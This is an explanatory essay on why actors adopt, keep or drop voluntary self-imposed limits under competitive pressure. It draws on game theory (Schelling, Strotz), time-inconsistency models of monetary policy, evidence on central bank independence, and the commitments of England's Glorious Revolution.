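# Voluntary self-imposed limits under competitive pressure: why they are adopted, when they last and when they are dropped

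## What is a self-imposed limit, and when is a promise to keep it credible?

A self-imposed limit is a restriction that an actor places on its own future conduct without being required to by an outside authority. Examples include a manufacturer's pledge not to advertise to children, a state's renunciation of a weapon it could build, and an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards a model needs if it has certain abilities. Such limits are hard to keep when the actor has rivals, because it loses money or time by holding back, the rivals may gain whatever it gives up, and no higher authority enforces the promise.

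Those who set a limit on themselves can usually remove it later. Game theorists therefore distinguish announcing a limit from making a commitment, which is a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. A company that publishes a pledge on its website has announced a limit, and it makes a commitment if it also signs a contract that requires it to pay a large sum for breaking the pledge.

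### Two reasons for binding oneself

The chapter *Ulysses Revisited*, by the social theorist Jon Elster, grants that most people, most of the time, rightly prefer more options to fewer. Two economists working separately in the mid-1950s explained the main exceptions, in which it makes sense to give up options.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) studied bargains in which more for one side means less for the other, and argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay no more than $16,000, and the seller knows both figures. Calling $16,000 his final offer doesn't help the buyer, because the seller knows he would still gain by paying $18,000. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $18,000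 he would now gain $2,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. The bet makes some of the buyer's own options worse, but it improves his position because a seller who can see it has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

Schelling cautioned that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, warning that he will otherwise sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. A penalty therefore binds only as far as the person who would collect it is unwilling or unable to renegotiate. The commitment is weaker still when the actor can release itself, as a board can by amending its own policy. Schelling later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

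Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who faces no adversary, spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and can revise the plan at any date. Strotz showed that such a person will generally depart later from the plan that is best today, even if nothing unforeseen happens, unless the person discounts all future dates at one constant rate.

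Someone who counts a benefit today in full and any later benefit at half may make a plan and then abandon it. If he can have 6 next year or 10 the year after, he values them today at 3 and 5 and plans to wait. A year later, the 6 is immediate and counts in full, while the 10 still counts as 5, so he takes the 6. Someone who instead halved the weight with each further year would value the two at 3 and 2.5 today and at 6 and 5 a year later, so he would choose the 6 on both dates.

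Strotz thought a person who knows he may not follow his own plan has two sensible options. He can precommit, by closing off later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz's examples include Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return and his own decision to draw a nine-month salary over twelve months. Or he can choose the best plan that he will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. A firm that doubts its own resolve has a similar choice between a strict limit with a penalty attached and a looser one that it expects to keep.

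Strotz also remarked that later regret does not show that a precommitment was a mistake, since it would have had no purpose if its maker would never want to escape it. He thought that people precommit less than one might expect because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. A wish to drop a limit may therefore be the temptation that the limit was meant to block, or it may reflect something the maker could not have known. An outsider may be unable to tell which. Strotz asked what to think of a man who sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it, and did not claim to have an answer.

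Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus, or Ulysses, has his crew tie him up so that he cannot follow the Sirens' song. Elster made the story his model case in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and extended it to constitutions, though he later partly retracted that extension. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, the philosopher Verbeek (2007) reports that Elster defines self-commitment as acting now so that fewer options remain open later.

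Verbeek thinks this overlooks the decision itself. He argues that an office worker who decides on the way home not to join his friends in a bar then has a reason to walk past it, because people make plans partly to avoid last-minute mistakes and do well not to reopen them without new information. The argument has some force for organisations, where a policy can survive for years because nobody puts it back on the agenda. But it concerns the actor's own reasoning, which a rival cannot observe, so incentives remain the rival's better evidence of whether a limit will last.

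The purpose of a limit also affects when it makes sense to give it up. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed to deter, the only reason left to carry it out is the commitment itself. Similarly, a limit adopted to win restraint from rivals loses its original reason if they ignore it. A firm that adopted the same limit because it distrusted its own later judgement still has its original reason when rivals ignore the limit, and may need the limit more. Many real limits serve both purposes, so those who set them can later claim that either one was the main reason.

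### The kidnapper and his prisoner

Schelling's essay also gives a clear example of a promise that both sides want but neither can make credible. A kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, but only if the prisoner won't inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence in exchange for his freedom.

Game theorists work through such a problem by starting with the last decision, which here is the freed prisoner's. Informing would put the kidnapper in jail, and the prisoner loses nothing by it because the kidnapper no longer has any hold over him. So he informs. The kidnapper expects this and does not release him. Both end up worse off than if the prisoner had gone free and stayed silent. Even a sincere promise does not help, because the kidnapper has to predict what the prisoner will want once he is free.

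Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to give the kidnapper something to blackmail him with. If the prisoner has already done something that would expose him to blackmail, he can confess it. If not, he can commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. After his release he would still like to see the kidnapper in jail, but informing would now lead to his own exposure, and if he fears that enough he will keep quiet. The kidnapper can work this out too, so he lets the prisoner go.

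Game theorists call a promise credible if its maker will still want to carry it out when the time comes. The same applies to threats. Schelling held that a threat has no effect unless the person making it can show that he would have an incentive to carry it out afterwards. Unlike a threat, a promise has to be carried out even when it works. A self-imposed limit resembles a promise in this respect, and its maker may have to give something up every day that it holds.

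In ordinary business, commercial law supplies the missing incentive to keep a promise. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, and a company that no creditor could take to court would struggle to borrow. Schelling argued that the right to be sued is the power to make a promise. A voluntary limit often lacks that legal backing, so its maker needs a substitute, such as a bond, a hostage or a reputation at stake.

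### What a promise can do between rivals

Each competitor can promise to hold back. Suppose two firms each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back from a profitable but harmful practice or to defect by engaging in it. The table gives one firm's payoffs in two versions of this situation, and the rival's payoffs mirror them.

| The firm | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
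|---|---|---|---|
| defects | holds back | 5 | 2 |
| holds back | holds back | 3 | 3 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| holds back | defects | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the firm does better by defecting whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. The same is true for the rival, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Schelling used a game with this structure in his essay, though he did not call it a prisoner's dilemma, to show why promises need to be enforceable.

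If one firm announces in advance that it will hold back, the payoffs do not change. Defecting is still the firm's best choice, and the rival, knowing this, has no reason to believe the promise. Even a rival that was certain the firm would hold back would defect, because defecting would earn it 5 and holding back only 3. An unbreakable promise to hold back whatever the rival does would therefore leave the firm with 0.

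So the promise has to depend on the rival's conduct. If the rival chooses first and the firm is bound to answer restraint with restraint, the rival gets 3 by holding back. It gets only 1 by defecting, because the firm will defect in reply, so it holds back. As Schelling noted, one enforceable promise is enough in this case. When both choose at once, both must be able to make one. With these payoffs, a penalty of more than 2 for defecting would be enough, because defecting would then yield less than 3 instead of 5 if the other firm holds back, and less than 0 instead of 1 if it defects. Firms that expect to deal with each other again also have a reason to keep their promises, because cheating would put future agreements at risk.

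In the assurance game, only one payoff changes. Defecting alone now brings 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers leave a firm that defects alone or because the practice is dangerous to the firm that uses it. Each firm now prefers to hold back if the other does (3 against 2) and to defect if the other defects (1 against 0), so each needs assurance that the other will hold back. With these payoffs, a firm should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

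In an assurance game, a firm's announcement that it will hold back can be evidence that it will, because a firm that expects its rival to believe it also wants to keep its word. But the announcement isn't proof, because a firm that means to defect also does better if its rival holds back (a payoff of 2 rather than 1), and so would make the same announcement.

Much of the disagreement about voluntary restraint is about which of these games the rivals are playing. People who expect one firm's example to spread are assuming something close to the assurance game, while those who expect the restrained firm to lose its market are assuming a prisoner's dilemma. The rivals may not know which game they are in, because that depends on how much a lone defector would gain, and they may learn this only when somebody defects.

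### Kinds of limit and the ways they end

A unilateral limit applies whatever rivals do. It suits an actor that mainly distrusts its own later choices, but in a prisoner's dilemma it gives rivals no reason to adopt the same limit. A conditional limit applies only while rivals meet a stated condition, such as observing the same restriction. It can give them a reason to hold back, but someone has to judge whether the condition still holds, and this is often the party that would like to drop the limit.

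Several actors can also adopt a limit together. Each may promise to keep the limit whatever the others do, or they may agree that it lapses if one of them leaves. In either case, every actor faces the problem of making its promise enforceable. Schelling mentioned that oligopolists, the few large sellers in a concentrated market, may lobby for a "fair-trade" law. If they get it, an outside authority enforces the restriction and they no longer have to rely on each other's word.

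A limit can end in four ways. A firm that has promised not to sell a device before "adequate testing" can breach the promise by selling the device untested while the promise is still in force. It can reinterpret the promise by deciding that a week's trial counts as adequate. It can amend the wording so that only the larger models need tests. Or it can repeal the promise.

An actor that wants to escape a limit has good reason not to breach it openly. Schelling pointed out that a visible concession can mark the earlier commitment as a fraud and make others sceptical of the next one. A negotiator who has to give way therefore needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of the old commitment that the other side will accept. Vague terms, such as Schelling's examples of "productivity" and "proportionate contributions", make this easy.

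Sometimes nobody can tell whether the actor kept its word. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, said it would give larger aid allotments to countries with especially sound policies and smaller ones to countries without them. It had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Schelling thought the scheme implausible for that reason.

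Schelling's remedy was to attach commitments to visible acts, accept somewhat arbitrary lines, and leave little room for judgement. This is hard to reconcile with Strotz's point about uncertainty, because a precise line drawn early may prove to be in the wrong place. An escape clause, a provision written in advance for when the actor may suspend or loosen the limit, attempts to combine a precise line with room to adjust it. But it also gives rivals and critics a loophole to study, and Schelling warned that visible loopholes weaken a commitment from the start.

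For these reasons, counting open breaches is a poor way to measure durability, meaning how long a limit governs conduct before its maker breaks, reinterprets, amends or repeals it. In an invented example, twenty firms adopt the same limit. Five years later, one has openly broken it, four have reinterpreted it, six have loosened the text, three have repealed it, and six still observe it as written. Counting only open breaches gives a success rate of 95 per cent, although the original restriction survives in just 30 per cent of the firms. The bias is likely to be worst where limits are easiest to amend, because a firm that can change the text on its own authority rarely needs to break it.

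Some revisions tighten a limit, and others repair a rule that new facts have made pointless, so it would be a mistake to count every revision as a failure. A fairer test is whether the actor may now do what the original promise ruled out, and whether it has had anything to gain by doing so since making the promise. A limit that has lasted ten years is still untested if the actor would have gained nothing by breaking it.

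## Why does a rule that was best when made become tempting to break?

Strotz's planner dropped his plan because he gave the present too much weight. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a policymaker without that weakness would still want to drop the best plan, because other people act on what they expect the policymaker to do. Once they have acted, the promise has had its effect, and keeping it brings only disadvantages. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best today stops being best for the same actor once others have relied on it.

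### Houses on a flood plain

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of families would gain 30 by living there, floods would do 100 of damage to unprotected houses, and levees would cost the public 60. The families would stay away if they believed the government would never build levees. But once the houses stand, spending 60 saves 100, so a government that cares about its citizens builds the levees. The families foresee this and move in. They gain 30, the public pays 60, and the country is 30 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

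Even if the government sincerely announces that it will never build levees, the families have no reason to believe it, just as the kidnapper had no reason to believe his prisoner. A law against building on the flood plain would work because it applies before the houses exist.

Patents create the same temptation. Once someone has invented a product, the public gains most if everyone may copy it, so a government that judged each case afresh would never protect an inventor. Inventors would expect that and invent less. Kydland and Prescott noted that few people would take a policy of never granting protection seriously, and that economists instead ask how long a patent should last.

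They called a policy "consistent" if each decision is the best available at the time, given past decisions and assuming later ones will follow the same principle. In both examples the consistent policy does worse than a fixed rule. They insisted that the policymaker is neither stupid nor short-sighted, since he weighs all the future effects of each decision. But he leaves out how today's decision affected people earlier, when they were trying to predict it.

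Discretion can be worse than a rule because people behave differently when they know a policymaker is free to choose. Until 1977, as Fischer recalled in 1988, discretion had seemed at least as good as any rule, because a policymaker who was free to choose could always do what the rule prescribed.

### The inflation model

*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) puts the argument into a model small enough to solve by hand, in which inflation helps a government only when it comes as a surprise. Unexpected inflation can raise employment for a while, and it reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon calculated that with an American public debt of about $1 trillion in 1981, one extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. If lenders and workers expect the inflation, they build it into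 interest rates and wages, and the benefit disappears.

The policymaker wants to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ½ × (inflation)² − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise, and b is the value of one point of it. (Barro and Gordon also multiply the first term by a constant, set to 1 here.)

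In the first case, the policymaker chooses freely in each period and takes people's expectations as given, because they have already formed them. An extra point of inflation always gives him a benefit of b, while the harm it does equals the inflation rate already reached, so he raises inflation until it equals b. People can work this out, so they expect b. Nobody is surprised, and the loss is b²/2. With b = 4, inflation is 4 per cent and the loss is 8.

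Now suppose that he is bound by a rule. Expected and actual inflation are then equal whatever the rule prescribes, so the second term is zero and the best rule is no inflation, which gives a loss of 0. Employment is the same as under discretion, so the 4 per cent inflation there did not raise it.

But if people expect zero inflation, the policymaker can do better still by breaking the rule. Choosing 4 per cent brings a loss of 8 from the inflation itself and a gain of 16 from the surprise, for a net gain of 8, or b²/2. Barro and Gordon gave their policymaker the preferences of a typical citizen, so citizens would gain from the breach too, and the temptation does not come from the policymaker's self-interest.

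His reputation may restrain him, but in the model it is not enough to make him keep a promise of zero inflation. People who have been deceived expect the discretionary rate in the next period and then trust him again, so breaking the zero rule gains him 8 now and loses him 8 one period later. The later loss is worth only 8d today, where the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit of payoff a period later. Since 8d is always less than 8, he would break the promise, and people who understand this do not believe it.

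A looser target is easier to keep. If the target is T, cheating gains (b − T)²/2, since there is less room for surprise, and the loss of trust costs d(b² − T²)/2. The strictest target that will hold is the one at which these are equal. Dividing both by (b − T)/2 leaves b − T = d(b + T), which gives

T = b(1 − d)/(1 + d)

With b = 4, the strictest target is about 0.21 per cent for a patient policymaker (d = 0.9) and 1.33 per cent for a less patient one (d = 0.5).

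| Target (per cent) | Gain from cheating | Cost of lost trust, d = 0.9 | Cost of lost trust, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 7.20 | 4.00 |
| 0.21 | 7.18 | 7.18 | 3.99 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 6.75 | 3.75 |
| 1.33 | 3.56 | 6.40 | 3.56 |

In this model, a limit that rests on reputation alone has to be looser than the ideal, and looser still if its maker is impatient. A government that expects to lose the next election has a low d, and so does a firm that may not survive the year. The temptation also grows with b, which Barro and Gordon expected to be high in recessions, in wars and when public debt is large. A policymaker who promises the ideal does worse than one who promises T, because people foresee the breach and expect discretion from the start.

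The formula depends on how long distrust lasts. If it lasted two periods, the loss from breaking a zero target would be 8d + 8d², which is more than 8 whenever d is above about 0.62, and the ideal rule would hold. If trust returned at once, nothing would deter cheating. Barro and Gordon admitted that they could not say which length to expect. Long punishments also have a drawback when outsiders cannot tell bad luck from cheating, because an honest policymaker will sometimes suffer them. Reputation cannot deter cheating if everyone knows when the last period will be. The policymaker will cheat in that period, so he has no trust to protect in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

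### The price of rigidity and the proposed remedies

So far b has been constant. When it varies, a rule with no exceptions can do more harm than discretion. Suppose b is 1 in nine years out of ten and 21 in the tenth, perhaps because of a war, and people form their expectations before they know which kind of year it will be. The table shows Barro and Gordon's loss under five arrangements. A negative loss is a net benefit.

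| Arrangement | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in an emergency | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion | 1 | 21 | −13.5 |
| Central banker who counts inflation's harm 1.25 times | 0.8 | 16.8 | −14.4 |
| Rule of zero, with discretion in emergencies | 0 | 21 | −15.75 |
| Ideal contingent rule | −2 | 18 | −18 |

The fixed rule comes last here, but it would beat discretion if b varied less. If b were equally likely to be 2 or 4, its average would still be 3, but discretion would have an average loss of 4 and the fixed rule would still have none. In general, the fixed rule beats discretion in this model if b's standard deviation is smaller than its average. So an actor who cannot foresee how large the rare emergencies will be cannot be sure that a rigid limit is worth having.

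Under the ideal contingent rule, prices fall in ordinary years so that people expect zero inflation on average and the policymaker can surprise them with inflation in an emergency. Barro and Gordon compared this to investing in credibility when doing so requires little sacrifice. But reputation cannot sustain this rule in their model either, so the policymaker must accept a looser version.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough for the public to notice any deviation. They suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. They also suggested institutions that make rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations", but did not say who would declare an emergency.

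Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving the decision to a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than society does and so chooses less of it when left free. But such a banker also reacts too little when a shock requires action, so society should appoint somebody more conservative than itself only up to a point. In the example above, the best banker counts the harm of inflation only 1.25 times as heavily as society does, because emergencies matter so much. With b at 2 or 4, the best banker would count it 10 times as heavily.

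Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, combined a simple rule for normal times with discretion when a shock is large. Such an escape clause makes ordinary years worse even when nobody uses it, because people know that an emergency may come and so expect average inflation of 2.1 per cent (fourth row of the table). The policymaker is also tempted to call every year an emergency, because setting the rule aside gains him b²/2, which is 0.5 in an ordinary year and 220.5 in an emergency. Any fixed penalty between those figures would deter false claims and still allow real ones.

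*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) applies a penalty of this kind to delegation. In its model, a government appoints a conservative central banker and can overrule him, but incurs a penalty if it does. When a shock is extreme, the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled, so the government never uses its power even though that power changes what he does. The fact that an escape clause was never used is therefore weak evidence that it had no effect.

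These schemes become harder to run when only the actor knows how great its need is. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied a person who is tempted to overspend now but will also learn something about his real needs that nobody else can check. Under a condition on how those needs are distributed, the best arrangement requires him to save a minimum amount and lets him choose freely above it. It makes no exception for great need, because people with small needs would claim it too. So whether a limit should have an escape clause depends partly on whether outsiders can verify the event that triggers it. They can easily verify a war, for example, but may not be able to verify a firm's claim that its rivals have become reckless.

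### Evidence from central banks

Central banks provide the largest body of evidence on delegation, because many governments have given them control of interest rates, with varying degrees of legal protection. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence, which fits the model's prediction that the extra inflation brings no lasting benefit.

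Data from sixteen countries cannot establish whether central bank independence lowers inflation, and later work has not removed the doubt. *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses* (2025) describes a review that examined 294 estimates and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent. The effect looked genuine in formerly communist economies, but in other countries the review could not distinguish it from zero after adjusting for journals' preference for positive results.

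Newer studies follow countries over time. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, used an index of legal independence for 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. Reforms that raised independence slowed excess money growth, but the full effect took ten years and was stronger in democracies and in countries that had not reversed earlier reforms. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) likewise found a much larger effect on inflation in the long run than in the short run. The effect on credibility seems modest. European Central Bank researchers found that a reform of average size raised credibility, measured by how close inflation came to its target, by 6 per cent after ten years, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026). A government that grants independence may therefore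 leave office before most of the benefit arrives.

Legal independence may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a government can replace the governor without changing the law. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) examines 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. It uses news reports to identify which changes were politically motivated, so some may be misclassified. After a politically motivated change was announced, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a time. This is close to what the model predicts when a policymaker gives in to temptation.

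Long-term inflation expectations rose only when the new governor also held unorthodox views, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years. Across countries, those expectations were about 1 percentage point above target where most changes of governor were political, but they showed no such relation to the legal index.

### Does delegation solve the problem or move it?

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, objected that delegation only relocates the problem, because a government tempted to inflate will also be tempted to overrule or replace the central banker who prevents it, or to stop enforcing the banker's contract. McCallum also doubted that the temptation is as strong as the model implies, since a central bank that sees that repeated surprise inflation is futile can stop attempting it.

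The usual reply to the first point is that moving the problem can make it smaller. Changing a statute or dismissing a governor takes longer than changing an interest rate, attracts more attention and often needs other people's consent. On this view, delegation helps more when it is harder to undo, and should help little where a government can undo it with a telephone call.

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that independent central banks and low inflation both come from political support, above all from a financial sector that dislikes inflation and can defend the bank. He reported that a measure of this support predicted both, and that independence explained little about inflation once he had allowed for that support. If he is right, a country that copies Germany's central bank law but lacks similar political support will not get Germany's low inflation.

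The studies that follow countries over time answer part of this objection, because lasting national differences cannot explain why inflation changes after a reform or a political appointment. But political support can also change, and a country may protect its central bank in the same years that its voters turn against inflation. Jung and colleagues cite an argument by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors that allows for both views. Reform does little where rulers can ignore it or where other institutions already restrain them, so it should matter most in countries between these extremes.

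A dispute in the United States has since tested these arguments. President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, tried in August 2025 to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denies. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause", which is an escape clause in the delegation. The president's lawyers argued that the White House could define the cause and that courts could not review its decision (AP, *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means*, 2026). In June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four and left Cook in office while her case continues. On the same day it ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of other agencies at will. The majority in Cook's case said any change to the Fed's protection "must come from Congress, not the courts" (Mueller, *Supreme Court says Trump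 can’t fire Fed governor*, 2026).

This supports the reply to McCallum. The president had already dismissed the heads of several other agencies, but Cook kept her post because the law made her harder to remove. That protection survived by only one vote, however, and another episode fits Posen's account better. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over the cost of building renovations. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) reports that the department dropped the investigation after a Republican senator threatened to block the president's choice to succeed him.

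That successor, Kevin Warsh, took over in May 2026. Trump said he would not have picked him without expecting lower rates, but the Fed raised rates in September. Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026) attributes Warsh's firmness to persistent inflation and to doubts in financial markets about his independence. A central banker whom people suspect of obeying the president may have to be stricter to earn their trust, though one rate rise is weak evidence of this. Independence had not kept inflation on target either. The Business Times' *After Fed’s expected hold on rates, Warsh paints sanguine picture* reports that in October Warsh acknowledged the Fed had missed its 2 per cent goal for six years, though he said that people's expectations of inflation remained stable.

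Trump is still trying to remove Cook. The Court had noted that he could try again if he gave her notice and a chance to respond, and in October he set up a committee of three members of his administration to decide whether to recommend her dismissal. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of its closed hearing. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook's lawyers said in November that she would not attend because the panel appeared to be a cover for a decision already made.

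## Can a constitution bind the people who made it?

Congress could repeal the law that protects Lisa Cook. A country can make such a protection harder to remove by writing it into its constitution, which settles who may make and change all other laws. But McCallum's objection to delegation also applies to constitutions, because whoever is strong enough to make one may be strong enough to set it aside, and no police force above a sovereign state can stop them. Some constitutions have still held for generations. The standard example is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II.

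### A king who could not borrow

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) begins with a king who has borrowed money and must decide whether to repay it. Concern for his reputation may not be enough to make him repay, because a war that threatens his throne makes him value the future less just when he most needs cash. A king may also stop caring about one lender once he has found another. Edward I, for example, seized the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

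The Stuart kings, who ruled for most of the seventeenth century, had a poor record of repaying their debts. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. His son repaid them in 1628. In 1672 the Crown partly repudiated a debt of more than £1 million.

After 1688 the Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan by itself. Only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will, so he had less power over the courts that heard his subjects' claims. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, handled the government's loans and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have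 had to stop its own payments, and the government would have struggled to draw on its current loan.

North and Weingast call this settlement self-enforcing because each main party still had a reason to keep the bargain after making it. Opponents of the Crown had dethroned two kings within forty years, and the settlement set out the conduct that would provoke them again. The king also gained by complying, since Parliament now voted him enough money to fight a major war against France. Parliament could not easily behave as the king once had, because only the Crown could propose spending and the courts were independent of both Crown and Parliament.

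Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or from 2–3 per cent of national output to about 40 per cent. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to about 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that if lenders will lend a borrower far more at a lower rate, they must see that borrower as safer than before.

The growth of the debt is better evidence for this than the fall in interest rates. The series of long-term rates starts five years after the Revolution, so it includes no earlier rates for comparison. Earlier the Crown had paid between 6 and 30 per cent on small, short-term loans, and 14 per cent is well within that range.

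### What survives of the English case

The economic historian Gregory Clark tested the wider claim that private property became safer. If buyers had feared confiscation before 1688, they would have demanded high returns on land and houses, and those returns should have fallen once the fear had gone. In a 1996 article, he examined the assets of charities between 1540 and 1837 and found no link between returns and political events in the seventeenth century. For most private investors, he wrote, "nothing special happened in 1688". Gary Cox's chapter *Property Rights* (2016) discusses this alongside Stephen Quinn's study of a prominent London banker's loans, in which the Revolution seems to have raised the interest on private debt.

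In *Institutions*, a draft chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark also attributes the growth of public debt to the government's greater power to tax. Government spending averaged 2.2 per cent of national income between 1600 and 1688, and soon afterwards passed 10 per cent. A state with a larger income can carry a larger debt even if it is no more trustworthy than before. But this does not explain why Parliament became willing to grant the taxes.

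Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Glorious Revolution, and that Britain paid no less to borrow than European states that protected property less well. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run. Central bank reforms seem to work slowly too.

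However, lenders may have charged high interest rates even if they trusted Parliament to pay, because they could still fear that the Stuarts would return and refuse to honour Parliament's debts. A constitution can make a government more likely to keep its word without making it more likely to survive. Sussman and Yafeh themselves attribute the high rates partly to wars and instability.

The political scientist David Stasavage asked why Parliament would have wanted to protect lenders. Most of its members owned land, and few represented the London financiers who held the debt. Landowners could have gained from a default through lower taxes on land. *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage 2002) attributes the protection to party politics. The lenders belonged to the Whig party, a coalition that also agreed on religion and foreign policy and whose leaders could make its members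 vote together. The government's credibility as a borrower rose and fell with the party's control of Parliament and the ministries.

Giving more people a veto is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a credible promise. A single assembly that lenders control will repay them, while several assemblies that landowners control may not. Extra vetoes can even cause a default, because if revenue falls short and each house must approve new taxes, one refusal is enough to stop the payments. In France in 1715, one proposal for limited government was meant to make it easier to repudiate the debt.

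Stasavage's later article, *Partisan politics and public debt* (2007), dates the consolidation of Britain's financial revolution to 1715, when a long period of Whig dominance began. This resembles Posen's argument about the political support behind central banks.

*Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) defends a narrower version of the original thesis. On this account, the Stuarts' main problem was that nobody trusted them to respect Parliament's rights, and Parliament solved it by granting money for short periods. Charles II and James II had received the customs revenue for life, but William received it for successive terms of six months, six months, one year, four years and five years.

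Cox measured the power this gave Parliament as the share of the monarch's income it could cut off, discounting money more heavily the later the cut-off date. William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which about £2.2 million was not permanent. Discounted at 10 per cent for one year, the £2.2 million comes to about £2 million, or 69 per cent of their income. The figure for James II was 7 per cent. Tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million between 1665 and 1685, had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700.

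The war with France accounts for some of that increase, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the time limits. But the mechanism is plausible, because a king who must ask for money every year has less to gain from breaking his word than one who has been granted revenue for life. The criticisms from Clark and from Sussman and Yafeh do not undermine this mechanism, since it does not depend on safer private property or cheaper loans.

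### Why citizens need a clear line

Parliament could threaten to remove a king only if enough people would take part. The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Why a Constitution?* (1989) that a constitution is therefore unlike a contract, which an outside authority enforces. He compared it to a convention, which people follow because they expect others to and because it would be hard to agree on a replacement. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) models a similar idea as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens.

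An example with invented numbers shows how this works. The ruler can seize 3 from either group. A group gives up 1 whenever it resists, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist, in which case the ruler gets nothing and loses his throne. If he moves against the first group, resisting will save it 3 provided the second group joins in, so it should resist if it thinks the chance of that is better than one in three.

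The second group has lost nothing so far, but it expects to be the next victim if the seizure succeeds, and avoiding that later loss is worth 2 to it today. It should resist only if it thinks the first group is more likely than not to resist too. Their situation resembles the assurance game.

Now suppose the constitution has a strict but vague rule that the ruler may take nothing "without good cause". The ruler claims to have a good cause. The second group does not believe him, but it cannot tell whether the first group will think the claim worth fighting over. If it puts the chance of joint resistance at 40 per cent, resisting would save it 0.8 on average and cost 1, so it does not resist. The first group expects this and gives in. If the ruler takes 3 every year and alternates between the groups, each loses 1.5 a year on average.

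A looser rule can protect them better. Suppose it lets the ruler tax each group 1 a year but requires a vote of the assembly for anything more. Everyone can see whether a vote took place. If each group is now 90 per cent sure that the other will resist, resisting saves the second group 1.8 on average for the same cost of 1. Both would resist, and the ruler, foreseeing this, keeps to the tax. Each group loses 1 a year instead of 1.5. A strict rule would be better still if it were equally clear, but it doesn't protect either group if they read it differently.

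The English Bill of Rights forbade the king to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. As Cox points out, a king who meant to crush Parliament would therefore have had to break the law early, while his opponents still had time to organise.

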